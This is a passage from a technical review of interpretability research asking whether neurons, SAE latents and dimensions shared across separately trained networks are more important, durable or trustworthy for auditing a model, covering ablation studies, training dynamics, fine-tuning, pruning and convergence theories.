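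The choice of ranking also changes which neurons an auditor would see. In one English–Chinese network, the neuron that best detects text inside parentheses ranked 5th by MaxCorr and 85th by MinCorr, so an auditor who read only the top 50 would find it using MaxCorr but miss it using MinCorr. The choice of comparison networks also affects whether a neuron appears shared or nearly model-specific. A neuron for verb tense in an English–Arabic network had correlations of 0.66 and 0.57 with its best matches in the other two English–Arabic networks. Its best matches in the three networks that only copied English had correlations of 0.33, 0.19 and 0.03 in absolute value.

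### Removing shared neurons from GPT-2

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, ran a similar test on five GPT-2 Small models trained from scratch, with snapshots at 25%, 50% and 75% of training. They counted a neuron as shared if its excess correlation over 5 million tokens of text was above 0.5. The proportion of shared neurons rose from 4.7% at the first snapshot to 5.7% at the last. At the last snapshot, a threshold of 0.4 would have given 11.3%, and a threshold of 0.6 would have given 2.4%.

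More than 80% of the neurons that were shared at one snapshot were still shared at a later one, and in the last two layers the figure was above 90%. These neurons still had good matches, but they may not have kept responding to the same things. Nandan and colleagues report no comparable figure for the other neurons, so it's unclear whether shared neurons are unusually durable.

For the ablation, they set every shared neuron to zero and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

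$$D = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\sum_x p_t(x)\,\big(\log p_t(x) - \log q_t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_t(x)$ and $q_t(x)$ are the probabilities that the intact and ablated models assign to token $x$ at position $t$. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ averages over positions. The measure is zero if the ablation doesn't change the predictions. Removing the shared neurons changed the predictions substantially and raised the loss, while removing all the other neurons had very little effect. This held at every snapshot and all three thresholds.

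GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons in its feed-forward layers, of which about 2,100 were shared at the last snapshot and about 34,800 were not. This imbalance works against the conclusion that Nandan and colleagues draw. If the effects of single neurons added up, the average shared neuron would need more than 16 times the effect of the average unshared one for the totals to be equal.

This result is hard to believe at face value, because it would mean that about 94% of the model's feed-forward neurons could be deleted with little effect. Small sets of neurons can be enough for a narrow task. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how protein language models complete repeated segments of a protein. Keeping about 3% of the neurons in each relevant feed-forward layer preserved most of the performance. But they picked those neurons for that task, and they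 replaced the others with activations from an altered protein instead of zeros. Nandan and colleagues measured predictions on general text, which should draw on far more of the model.

A mistake in the ablation procedure or some property of these particular models could produce the same pattern. To check, researchers could remove 2,100 random unshared neurons with the same distribution over layers as the shared ones, then gradually increase the number. If the effect stays near zero up to 34,800, they should investigate how the model still works without those neurons.

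A good part of the overall result may also come from GPT-2's sensitivity to damage in its first layer, where shared neurons had by far the largest effect. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons for single words or word pieces are concentrated in the first two layers, and every later layer depends on information about the current word. When Nandan and colleagues compared the two groups layer by layer, the shared neurons had the larger average effect. This comparison is better evidence than the overall one, but it still doesn't match the groups for size, activation strength or weight norm.

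*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses the kind of control that is missing here. It compares ablating the target features with ablating each of 20 random sets of SAE features, matched to the target set in size, activation frequency and average strength. The target features had a role in learning from examples in the prompt. Removing them reduced accuracy more than the average control did in all 12 combinations of task and architecture. The same control would work for features selected by agreement between networks, although these features weren't selected that way.

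### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, moved the test from neurons to SAE latents. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. They then took one SAE as the reference and estimated a reappearance probability for each of its latents:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\right)\ge 0.7\right\}$$

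Here $e_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ in the reference SAE, $e_j^{(k)}$ is that of latent $j$ in SAE $k$, and $N$ is 95. The bracketed expression counts as 1 if SAE $k$ contains a close match and 0 otherwise. A latent with a match in 76 of the other 95 SAEs has a reappearance probability of 0.8. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About half of the latents were stable and about a tenth were unstable, with relatively few in the middle.

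All 96 SAEs were trained on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, and only the dictionary seed varied. Because the experiment used only one network, it can't establish that features shared between networks matter more to what a network does.

The stable and unstable latents differed in several respects:

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tokens on which a latent is active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
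| Automatic explanations that contain "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Automatic explanations that contain "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Effective number of dimensions the decoder vectors span, as a share of the layer's 768 | 80–81% | 59–65% |

Unstable latents mostly responded to spelling, such as words that start with "Div", while stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or topics. Explanations of stable latents were also better at predicting where the latent would be active, with 4.5 times as many perfect scores. GPT-5 could tell stable latents from unstable ones with 88% accuracy by reading only their explanations.

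Gerasimov and colleagues removed either $N$ random stable latents or $4N$ random unstable ones from the SAE's reconstruction. They measured how much worse the reconstruction became, then fed it back into GPT-2 and measured the next-token loss. Removing the unstable latents did little damage on either measure, while removing a quarter as many stable latents did much more.

The factor of four is meant to make up for the lower activation frequency of unstable latents, and it more than does so. Four unstable latents are active on $4 \times 0.18\% = 0.72\%$ of tokens in total, compared with 0.44% for one stable latent. But the comparison doesn't match activation strength, and stable latents are more likely to activate very strongly. The reconstruction error from removing a latent grows roughly with the square of its activation. By that estimate, one stable latent would account for as much of the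 reconstruction as four unstable ones if it were only about 28% stronger when active ($\sqrt{0.72/0.44} \approx 1.28$). One version of the experiment rescaled the damaged reconstruction to its original length, but this doesn't equalize what the two groups contributed.

The reconstruction test is also somewhat circular. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, so every run should find the latents that contribute most to reconstruction. The effect on next-token loss is a less circular test, because GPT-2's loss is not used to train the SAEs.

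Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different SAEs span much the same subspace even though their individual directions differ, so these latents are not just noise. They reproduced this in an artificial dataset with 32 dimensions and 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly under every seed, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. When many features share a few dimensions, an SAE can divide them up in many nearly equivalent ways, and the seed determines which one it learns.

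This weakens the case for ignoring unstable latents. Removing one at random does little, but the region they share may still hold something that matters. New SAEs built from the latents that recurred most often, then trained briefly, reconstructed nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. However, some of their latents drifted towards directions that recur less often, presumably because those directions help with reconstruction. Even after 10 billion tokens of training, about 8% of latents were still unstable.

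The best reason to take reappearance seriously is a control experiment on an untrained GPT-2. SAEs trained on its activations had few stable latents over a wide range of matching thresholds, while SAEs trained on the activations of the trained GPT-2 had many. Automatic explanations could score well for both models. Reappearance therefore reflects something GPT-2 learned in training, which a plausible explanation alone does not show.

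### No relationship across 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared far more networks. Their 162 models varied in architecture, training data and training task, and they ran 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object through each. From the second-to-last layer of each model, they computed a similarity $S_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for every pair of photographs. They then looked for a table $W$ of nonnegative numbers, with a row for each photograph and 50 columns, such that

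$$S \approx WW^\top$$

Each column is a dimension. One might have high values for photographs of food, another for photographs with a particular texture. Two photographs count as similar if they score high on the same dimensions. The 162 models had 50 dimensions each, for a total of 8,100.

Every dimension assigns numbers to the same photographs, so comparing dimensions across models is simple. Mahner and colleagues paired the dimensions of each two models one to one and scored each pair by the square of its cosine similarity, $s$. Unrelated nonnegative columns also have some similarity, so they corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs, much as Gröger and colleagues corrected CKA. With $a$ as the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, they averaged the corrected scores over the other $M-1$ models:

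$$\mathrm{universality}(m,k) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m'\neq m}\max\left(\frac{s_{m'}-a_{m'}}{1-a_{m'}},\,0\right)$$

The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, compared with a median of 0.84 between repeated factorizations of the same model.

The researchers estimated each dimension's importance by removing it and measuring how much less of the variation in $S$ the other 49 explained. The rank correlation between universality and importance was 0.01 across all dimensions, and the median correlation within a single model was 0.08. By this measure, model-specific dimensions contribute about as much to a model's representation as shared ones do.

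Universality did predict whether people saw something in common among a dimension's top photographs. Human raters looked at these photographs for 1,059 of the dimensions and judged whether they shared an object or concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. The raters answered "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. Universal dimensions also tended to group photographs by the kind of object, with a rank correlation of 0.63.

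Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognizing objects ($r = 0.74$), and at predicting which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out ($r = 0.76$). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted people's choices with an average accuracy of 42%, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. Universality rose in eight of nine models that other researchers had trained further to match human similarity judgements.

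The dimensions that many vision models share are easier for people to understand and more like human vision, but they don't explain more of the model's own similarity structure. Models with more universal dimensions also weren't more accurate on ImageNet (a rank correlation of $-0.04$ over 101 models).

This is the best evidence against the claim that shared features matter more, but Mahner and colleagues never removed a dimension from a model and measured the effect on its output. A dimension could explain much of the similarity between photographs even if the final layer doesn't use it, as in Nguyen and colleagues' study, where one network's strongest direction tracked blue backgrounds. As with dictionary seeds, some dimensions with low universality may also be accidents of the factorization, because agreement between repeated factorizations of one model was as low as 0.23 for some dimensions.

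### How well researchers can measure a neuron's importance

A correlation between agreement and importance can't be high if the measure of importance is mostly noise. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) tested for such noise in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 250,000 feed-forward neurons. Mishra used half of the data to estimate how much removing neurons raises the loss on the model's written reasoning about school mathematics problems, then repeated the estimate on the other half and compared the two rankings.

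| Neurons removed together | Rank correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

For single neurons, the ranking from one half of the data did not predict the ranking from the other half. Removing one neuron typically had an effect about a quarter the size of the smallest one that the method could distinguish from rounding error. The individual effects also did not sum to the effect of removing neurons together. In all 50 groups of 100 neurons, the sum was negative, which would suggest that removing the group lowers the loss, but removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 of them.

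These results come from one model family and one kind of task. Part of the noise may also come from the method, since a gradient-based approximation of single-neuron effects had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with real ablations. The results don't undermine the experiments of Bau and colleagues or Nandan and colleagues, who removed at least 50 neurons at a time, but they limit what an auditor can conclude from those experiments. Researchers can use ablation to test whether 100 shared neurons matter more than another 100, but they often can't test whether one shared neuron matters more than another, at least when the measure is average loss.

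Removing a larger group of features can leave accuracy almost unchanged even if the model normally uses them. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines SAE features that help GPT-2 choose the right name to complete a sentence. Removing a single feature reduced the right name's lead in the model's raw scores by an average of 0.67 on prompts where the answer was the name associated with that feature. But with 15 such features removed together, the model was still correct on 98.4% of prompts. Other parts of the model can evidently make up for the loss.

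Removing more features does not always have a larger effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing the 96 most important of a set of features from a Gemma 2 model changed 31% of its true-or-false answers, but removing all 126 changed only 10%. The last 30 features influenced the answers in inconsistent directions, and removing them partly reversed the effect of removing the first 96. A study that compares shared and unshared features at only one set size could therefore get a different result at another size.

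### Why the studies disagree

Mahner and colleagues measured importance to the representation, while the others measured importance to the output. This difference explains only part of the disagreement, because Gerasimov and colleagues also measured reconstruction and found a large gap between stable and unstable latents.

A better explanation is that one study compared SAEs trained on the same network, while the other compared separately trained networks. SAEs trained on the same network all reconstruct the same activations, so a feature that accounts for much of the variance is likely to appear in every dictionary. Separately trained networks don't share a target in this way, so a direction can dominate one and be absent from another, as happened with the blue backgrounds. The range of importance probably matters too. Mahner and colleagues kept only 50 dimensions per model, so each had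 to explain a fair amount, while a dictionary of 16,384 latents has room for many that contribute little. A narrower range of importance tends to hide a correlation.

The remaining evidence that features shared between networks have larger effects on the output comes from Bau and colleagues and from Nandan and colleagues. Their results agree, and it would be surprising if the relationship vanished entirely with better controls. But shared neurons differ from others in ways that would make them look important anyway. Gurnee and colleagues found that they usually have large weights. If two neurons have the same activations and one has output weights twice as large, ablating that one changes the residual stream twice as much, whether or not any other network has a similar neuron. Features that are active more often or more strongly, and neurons in the first layer, would also look more important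 regardless of whether other networks share them.

An auditor can get a feature's weight norm, activation frequency and layer from the audited model alone, without training or obtaining a second network. Agreement is therefore worth the extra work as a guide to importance only if it still predicts the effect of ablation among features that are alike in these respects. None of the four studies tests this. If the aim were instead to understand why features recur, one could reasonably object to controlling for these properties, since large weights and frequent activity may be exactly how a feature's importance shows up in a network.

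### Average loss and rare behaviour

All of these measures average over ordinary inputs, which is a bigger problem for an audit than any of the confounds. If a feature is active on a fraction $f$ of tokens, and removing it raises the loss by $\delta$ only on those tokens, its average effect is $f\delta$. A neuron for commas with $f = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$ has an average effect of 0.0005. A feature that completely changes the model's answer once in a million tokens, with $\delta = 10$, has an average effect of 0.00001, so the comma neuron is 50 times more important by this measure. On the 5 million tokens that Nandan and colleagues used, the rare feature would be active about five times.

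The translation networks give a concrete sense of how much an average can hide. Bau and colleagues found neurons that track verb tense and changed their activations to see whether the translation would follow. In the English–Spanish network, changing one neuron turned past tense into present in 67% of cases, at a cost of about 2 BLEU points. Erasing the 50 least shared neurons cost 2 to 3 points. So a loss that looks negligible on average is large enough to cover a systematic change in meaning, and the low cost of erasing unshared neurons is not evidence that they do nothing an auditor would care about. (The tense neurons themselves had fairly good matches in other translation networks, so they are not an example of a model-specific feature.)

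A component's measured importance can depend almost as much on which tokens a researcher scores as on which inputs they use. Mishra ranked the attention heads of four models by their effect on the final answer and again by their effect on the reasoning before it. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.12 to 0.35. In the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy was 27.6 points lower after removing the heads ranked least important for the final answer than after removing the same number ranked least important for the reasoning.

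Measuring importance on a specific task can also reveal model-specific features that matter. Pomerants and colleagues compared two protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, that complete repeated segments almost equally well, with accuracies of 79.0% and 79.7% when the copies differ slightly. Both models use much the same mechanism, but ESM-3 also relies on some neurons that respond to the protein's local folded shape, and ESM-C uses no such neurons for this task. The researchers link this difference to training, since ESM-3 learned from protein structures as well as sequences. This method requires knowing which task to test, so an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour could not use it.

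## Whether shared features stay the same under further training and new data

Another argument for auditing shared features first is that they may be more stable, so an auditor's notes on them would stay valid for longer. Some evidence from whole layers indirectly supports this, but researchers have hardly tested it for individual features.

### What can change

A feature can be stable in one respect and not in another:

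- *Survival under training.* Does the network still have the feature after more training, or after fine-tuning (a shorter round of training on narrower data)?
- *Stable responses.* Does the feature respond to the same things on unfamiliar inputs?
- *Stable effects.* Does ablating or amplifying the feature still change the output in the same way?

Recurrence across seeds differs by definition from stability, because it compares two networks under the same conditions, while stability compares one network with itself under different conditions. Gerasimov and colleagues call some latents stable, but they mean only that the latents recur across dictionary seeds. Testing whether recurrence predicts stability therefore requires several networks and a change of conditions, and most of the relevant studies have only one or the other.

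### Features that form early

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) followed features through the training of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They trained separate SAEs on four layers at each of seven checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They then matched latents one to one between consecutive checkpoints, accepting a match if the activations had a correlation of at least 0.5.

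They single out a group of broad features that lasted through at least four of the six checkpoints after the start of training. A feature is broad if it activates on most of the tokens that activate many narrower features. The smaller model had 51 such features and the larger one had 49, and most were already present after the first 1% of training. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats, from removing each group, alongside the rise for two comparison groups of about the same size.

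| Features removed together | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Broad and persistent | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Broad but less persistent | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Active equally often, with no narrower features nested inside | −0.01 | 0.24 |

Removing the persistent features did the most damage in both models, but in the smaller model the uncertainty ranges for the first two rows overlap widely, so persistence may add little there. Most of the damage came from features that an auditor would learn little from. In the smaller model, removing the 19 features with the least convincing labels raised the loss by 0.91 (with a very wide uncertainty range), while removing the other 32 raised it by 0.001. Many of those 19 features responded to broken characters and fragments of Asian scripts.

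These features responded to the same text from early in training, but their decoder directions kept changing. Resetting the 51 directions to their step-1,000 values raised the final model's loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the features. So an auditor who compares checkpoints by the cosine similarity of decoder directions could conclude that a feature has disappeared when it still responds to the same text.

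Broad features were far more likely to last. In the smaller model, 43% of the quarter of features with the most varied activity at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the quarter with the least varied activity. Some features may appear to have vanished only because different SAEs learned different features, since each was trained on well under a million tokens. The study also counted a feature as active only if it responded to at least 0.5% of the sampled tokens, which excludes any feature for a rare trigger phrase.

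Most of a long-lived set of features can still disappear later in training. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's loss kept improving. An SAE trained on ten times as much data gave almost the same number. So an auditor can't assume that old notes on a model's features still apply just because the model performs as well as before.

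Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with a few more seeds, and the number of persistent features varied by at most 12%. But they compared only how many features persisted, not which ones, and they don't specify whether the seeds were for the networks or the SAEs. The study therefore doesn't establish that the same 50 or so features recur in other networks.

### Features that gain and lose importance

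Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, avoided matching separate SAEs by training a crosscoder on several checkpoints at once. The crosscoder computes one set of latents from all the checkpoints' activations and has a separate decoder for each checkpoint. For each latent, they estimated the effect $\mathrm{IE}_c$ of ablating it at checkpoint $c$ on the model's preference for the correct verb form, then computed each checkpoint's share of the total:

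$$\mathrm{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_{c'}|}$$

These are some of the shares for Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training:

| What activates the latent | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
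| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Accuracy on these verbs had levelled off by 4 billion tokens, but the features contributing to it kept changing, mostly from detectors for particular word pieces to more general grammatical ones. The "man" latent would look stable in a comparison of only the first and last checkpoints, but it contributed almost nothing in between. The model may still have represented the feature during that period without using it for this task.

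Bayazit and colleagues trained each crosscoder from three seeds but used only one training run of each language model, so they didn't test whether features recur across networks either.

One plausible reason to expect shared features to persist is that agreement between networks also forms early. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, found that image networks from different seeds reached most of their eventual alignment within the first pass through the training data. In Pythia-160M, alignment between seeds peaked at about 8–10 billion tokens and then levelled off or fell slightly, while the models kept improving up to 300 billion. Early features could be both shared and persistent if they reflect simple statistics of the data. But these measurements cover whole layers, and nobody seems to have checked whether the individual features that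 persist are the ones that recur.

### Differences that further training leaves in place

If only shared features were durable, training two networks on the same data for long enough should remove most of the differences between them. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested this with 20 pairs of small networks that classify handwritten digits. The networks in a pair started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits in the same sequence. Mutlu measured the remaining difference at two layers:

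$$H = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CKA}_1 + \mathrm{CKA}_2}{2}$$

In 16 of the 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other. At that point $H$ averaged 0.139, where 0 means no difference, and the two networks disagreed on about 3% of test images. In a separate experiment with five pairs, $H$ was 0.153 after 10,000 steps of common training and 0.190 after 50,000. The effect also appeared when both networks had always trained on all ten digits and only the order of upright and rotated images differed.

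A new linear classifier trained on 500 examples per digit did almost equally well on either network's activations, so much the same information was available in both. The networks differed mostly in how they represented the digits.

Like any CKA score, $H$ can't identify which features differ, and comparing the result with pairs that differ only in seed would help show whether 0.139 is a large gap. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that model-specific structure is short-lived. It also means that an auditor's comparison networks may lack some of the audited model's features just because they were trained on their data in a different order.

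### Fine-tuning and pruning

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of whether shared features survive fine-tuning better than model-specific ones. In the closest result, Nandan and colleagues found that shared neurons persist during pretraining, but they did not compare this persistence with that of other neurons.

A direct test looks feasible. *From Weights to Features* (2026) and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) both take an SAE trained on the original model, freeze it, and track its latents during fine-tuning. If $f_i(x;\theta)$ is the activation of latent $i$ on input $x$ in a model with weights $\theta$, and $\theta_0$ are the original weights, its average drift is

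$$\mathrm{drift}_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left|f_i(x;\theta)-f_i(x;\theta_0)\right|$$

Researchers could sort latents by how often they recur in other networks, then compare how much the shared and model-specific ones drift. They would need to match the two groups on activation frequency and strength, because a latent with large activations can drift more.

A frozen SAE could also make a feature seem to have weakened even if it responded to exactly the same text. Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning will rotate features' directions but preserve what activates them. If a direction turned by 60°, an encoder still aligned with the old direction would pick up only about half of the activation, because $\cos 60° = 0.5$. A frozen SAE also has no latent for a feature that fine-tuning creates, and that may be the feature an auditor most needs to find.

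Pruning, which shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero, is a rough substitute for fine-tuning when testing whether features persist. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained SAEs on three small language models before and after pruning, and counted a latent as surviving if the pruned model's SAE had a close match by decoder cosine similarity. In Gemma 3 with the smallest 30% of weights removed, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. The best-preserved latents were no more important than the worst-preserved, since ablating one of either kind changed the output by about the same amount.

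This seems to contradict the Pythia result, where broad features lasted longest, but I suspect much of the difference comes from how the SAEs were initialized. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds shared only 1–4% of their latents. SAEs for the original and lightly pruned models, apparently trained from the same seed, shared 50–80%. Borobia and colleagues take this gap as evidence that their survival rates reflect pruning. A simpler explanation is that many latents stayed close to their common starting directions. Rarely active latents get the fewest updates, so they would move least and appear to survive best. Comparing SAEs trained from different seeds on the original and pruned models would test this.

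Good reconstruction also doesn't mean that the model still works the same way. After a gentler method removed half of Gemma 3's weights, a public SAE trained on the original model left only 2.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 1.1% before pruning. But the pruned model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, had risen from 64 to 34,020.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether networks that agree on ordinary pictures still agree on unusual ones. They compared image networks of the same design from different seeds on 17 sets of altered pictures, rotating one network's layer to best match the other's. Early layers stayed about as well aligned as on ordinary pictures. Later layers diverged, and their alignment was lowest on the sets where the networks were least accurate.

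The early layers, which were the most alike to begin with, are also where agreement between the two networks holds up best. This mildly supports auditing shared features first. However, agreement between networks doesn't measure whether responses within each network are stable. On strange inputs, both networks could change in the same way and stay aligned, or only one could change.

The result is also a reason for auditors to recompute matches on unusual inputs, because a feature in a later layer may have a good counterpart on ordinary text but a poor one on the inputs where the model misbehaves. Copying a label from another network would be riskiest in those cases.

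### Detecting a feature and controlling it

A feature can respond to the same thing as before and still lose much of its effect on the output. *From Correlation to Cause* found this when the prompts were reworded for ten of the GPT-2 features that help the model choose the right name to complete a sentence. The original prompts had the form "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". The reworded ones had the form "After Mary and Tom arrived at the shop, it was Tom who handed a book to".

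Rewording the prompts did not seem to affect detection. AUC, the probability that a feature is more active on a random prompt where its name is the answer than on a random contrasting prompt, was 1.00 for both wordings. But ablating a feature lowered the right name's lead by an average of 0.89 on the original prompts and only 0.42 on the reworded ones. For the "Sid" feature, the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08. The attention head that contributes most to the answer kept nearly all of its effect, so the model was still solving the task in much the same way.

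To see how this can happen, let $z$ be the feature's activation, $d$ its decoder vector, and $g$ the gradient of the name's lead with respect to the layer's activations. For a small ablation, the lead falls by approximately

$$\Delta \approx z\,(g\cdot d)$$

AUC depends only on $z$, while the effect also depends on $g$, which describes how the later layers use that direction. The activations fell by only 10–20% after rewording, so the effect per unit of activation must have fallen by roughly 40–50%.

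An auditor can use a feature for monitoring if it activates when the model represents the name, even if the model doesn't rely on that feature. Intervening on the feature, such as ablating it to suppress a behaviour, works only if later layers depend on it. An ablation that worked in testing could therefore fail on a new kind of prompt while a monitor using the same feature still worked.

The perfect AUC makes monitoring look easier than it is. The contrasting prompts didn't contain the name, so a feature that detected only the name's presence would have scored just as well. AUC also summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, while a deployed monitor has to use one. In a related test with a fixed threshold, the false alarm rate doubled when the prompts changed. When the researcher tried eight new names, none of the ten features was the most active one for any of them.

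The experiment used one network and one SAE, so it can't show whether shared features keep their effects better than model-specific ones. Researchers could answer this directly by repeating the rewording test on features already ranked by how often they recur across network seeds.

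## Whether agreement makes a feature trustworthy

Agreement between networks is good evidence that a feature is trustworthy, meaning real and accurately labelled, only if the networks don't share whatever might cause a fluke. In that case, a fluke in one network is unlikely to turn up in four others. An auditor therefore needs to know why separately trained networks agree.

### Structure in the world

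The networks may agree because they are all modelling the same world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that increasingly capable networks converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their data or training objective. Much of their evidence comes from pictures paired with captions. For each picture, they listed the pictures that a vision model represents most similarly, then made a corresponding list from a language model's representations of the captions. The two lists overlap more when the language model is more capable.

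If the hypothesis is right, a feature that appears in many capable networks probably tracks something real. But the evidence that survived Gröger and colleagues' calibration is mostly about which inputs models place near each other. Unrelated models rarely agree on this by chance. With 1,024 pictures, two of them would share about 1% of each picture's ten nearest neighbours, however wide the models are.

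*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that broader convergence is still an open question. Gröger and colleagues calibrated the best score over all pairs of layers, and the best score expected by chance rises with the effective number of dimensions. In the LLaMA-1 family, this calibration changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared models at a fixed depth, the trend among language models kept its sign.

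They also partly answer *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), which found that the overlap between neighbour lists falls sharply on larger sets of inputs. Among 1,000 pictures, the ten nearest are the closest 1%, but among 100,000 they are the closest 0.01%, so the larger set tests much finer distinctions. Another critique, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), found larger-scale agreement in minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the shortest possible set of links. However, about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so most of this agreement is also local.

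Some objections are more basic. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may converge on a common statistical model but disputes that this implies a single underlying reality, since some of the agreement may reflect spurious correlations.

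The main limitation for an audit is that all this evidence concerns which inputs a network represents as similar. Rotating a layer's activations preserves every distance between inputs, so the evidence would be the same if each network mixed its features differently. Even if the hypothesis were fully confirmed, it would therefore give little reason to trust a particular neuron or latent.

### Few ways to solve a hard task

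*Contravariance Theory* argues that harder tasks have fewer economical solutions, so two economical networks that solve the same hard task must be alike. This argument extends to individual neurons. The proof for one common type of network uses the bend in the ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Suppose a linear map converts one network's activations into the other's, both before the ReLU and at the next layer. A linear map can't remove a bend, so every neuron whose bend matters in one network must have a counterpart in the other that bends at the same place.

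Let $d$ be the number of neurons in the layer, and let $m$ be the smallest number of active bends with which a network of this design could do the task equally well. Then

$$\text{share of neurons with an exact match} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{d}$$

If a layer has 1,000 neurons and the task needs at least 700 of them, at least 70% have a match. A further theorem shows that if networks without redundant neurons have final layers that agree up to a linear map, their earlier layers must match neuron by neuron, apart from rare exceptions. In transformers, the results for individual neurons hold inside the feed-forward layers but not in the residual stream.

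Yamins and Nayebi's theorems are hard to reconcile with results from GPT-2, where Gurnee and colleagues found clear counterparts for only 1–5% of neurons. This is probably because real networks don't meet the theorems' conditions. The relationship between two GPT-2 models may be too far from linear for the bound to be informative, and many of their neurons are near-duplicates. Yamins and Nayebi leave for future work the assumptions that trained networks contain little redundancy and that training doesn't favour the exceptional cases.

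Where the explanation holds, the task requires the shared feature, which is good evidence that the network uses it. But the task is to fit the training data, so if a shortcut helps fit that data, economical networks will share the shortcut too.

### Predictions that fix a representation

Identifiability results work out how much of a representation a network's predictions determine. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied a broad class of models that includes ordinary classifiers and language models. These models give output $y$ for input $x$ the probability

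$$p(y\mid x) \propto \exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the last layer's representation of the input, and $g(y)$ is a learned vector for the output. Suppose a second network, with $f'$ and $g'$, makes exactly the same predictions. Dividing the probability of each output by that of a fixed output $y_0$ and taking logarithms gives

$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big) = f'(x)\cdot\big(g'(y)-g'(y_0)\big)$$

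If $f$ and $f'$ have the same number of dimensions, choose that many outputs $y$ and stack the differences as the rows of matrices $L$ and $L'$. Then $Lf(x) = L'f'(x)$, and if the outputs vary enough for both matrices to be invertible,

$$f'(x) = (L')^{-1}L\,f(x)$$

So the two representations differ only by a linear map. That explains why measures such as SVCCA can find strong agreement, but a linear map can mix features freely, so the result determines the space but not the individual features within it. The predictions also don't have to be correct, because two networks that make identical mistakes satisfy the same equations.

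The training procedure affects which properties of a representation can differ between runs. Shi and colleagues prove this for a linear autoencoder, where the output step can undo any invertible change to the representation. The training procedure selects one of these changes, and so determines whether distances in the representation agree between runs. Their experiments confirmed the main predictions in the simple models, but several of these predictions failed in some trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions.

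### Common data and methods

The least reassuring explanation for agreement between networks is that people build most of them in similar ways from similar data. *Convergence Without Understanding* compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found an average CKA (centered kernel alignment, a measure of how similar two networks' representations are) of 0.612. Untrained models with the same architectures scored 0.864, so training had made the models less alike by this measure.

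The small number of inputs could explain part of the higher figure. On 800 problems, two unrelated layers of 4,096 equally variable neurons would have a CKA of about 0.84. But the overlap between neighbour lists, which is barely affected by the number of inputs, was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. Models with similar architectures evidently agree a good deal just because they process the same text.

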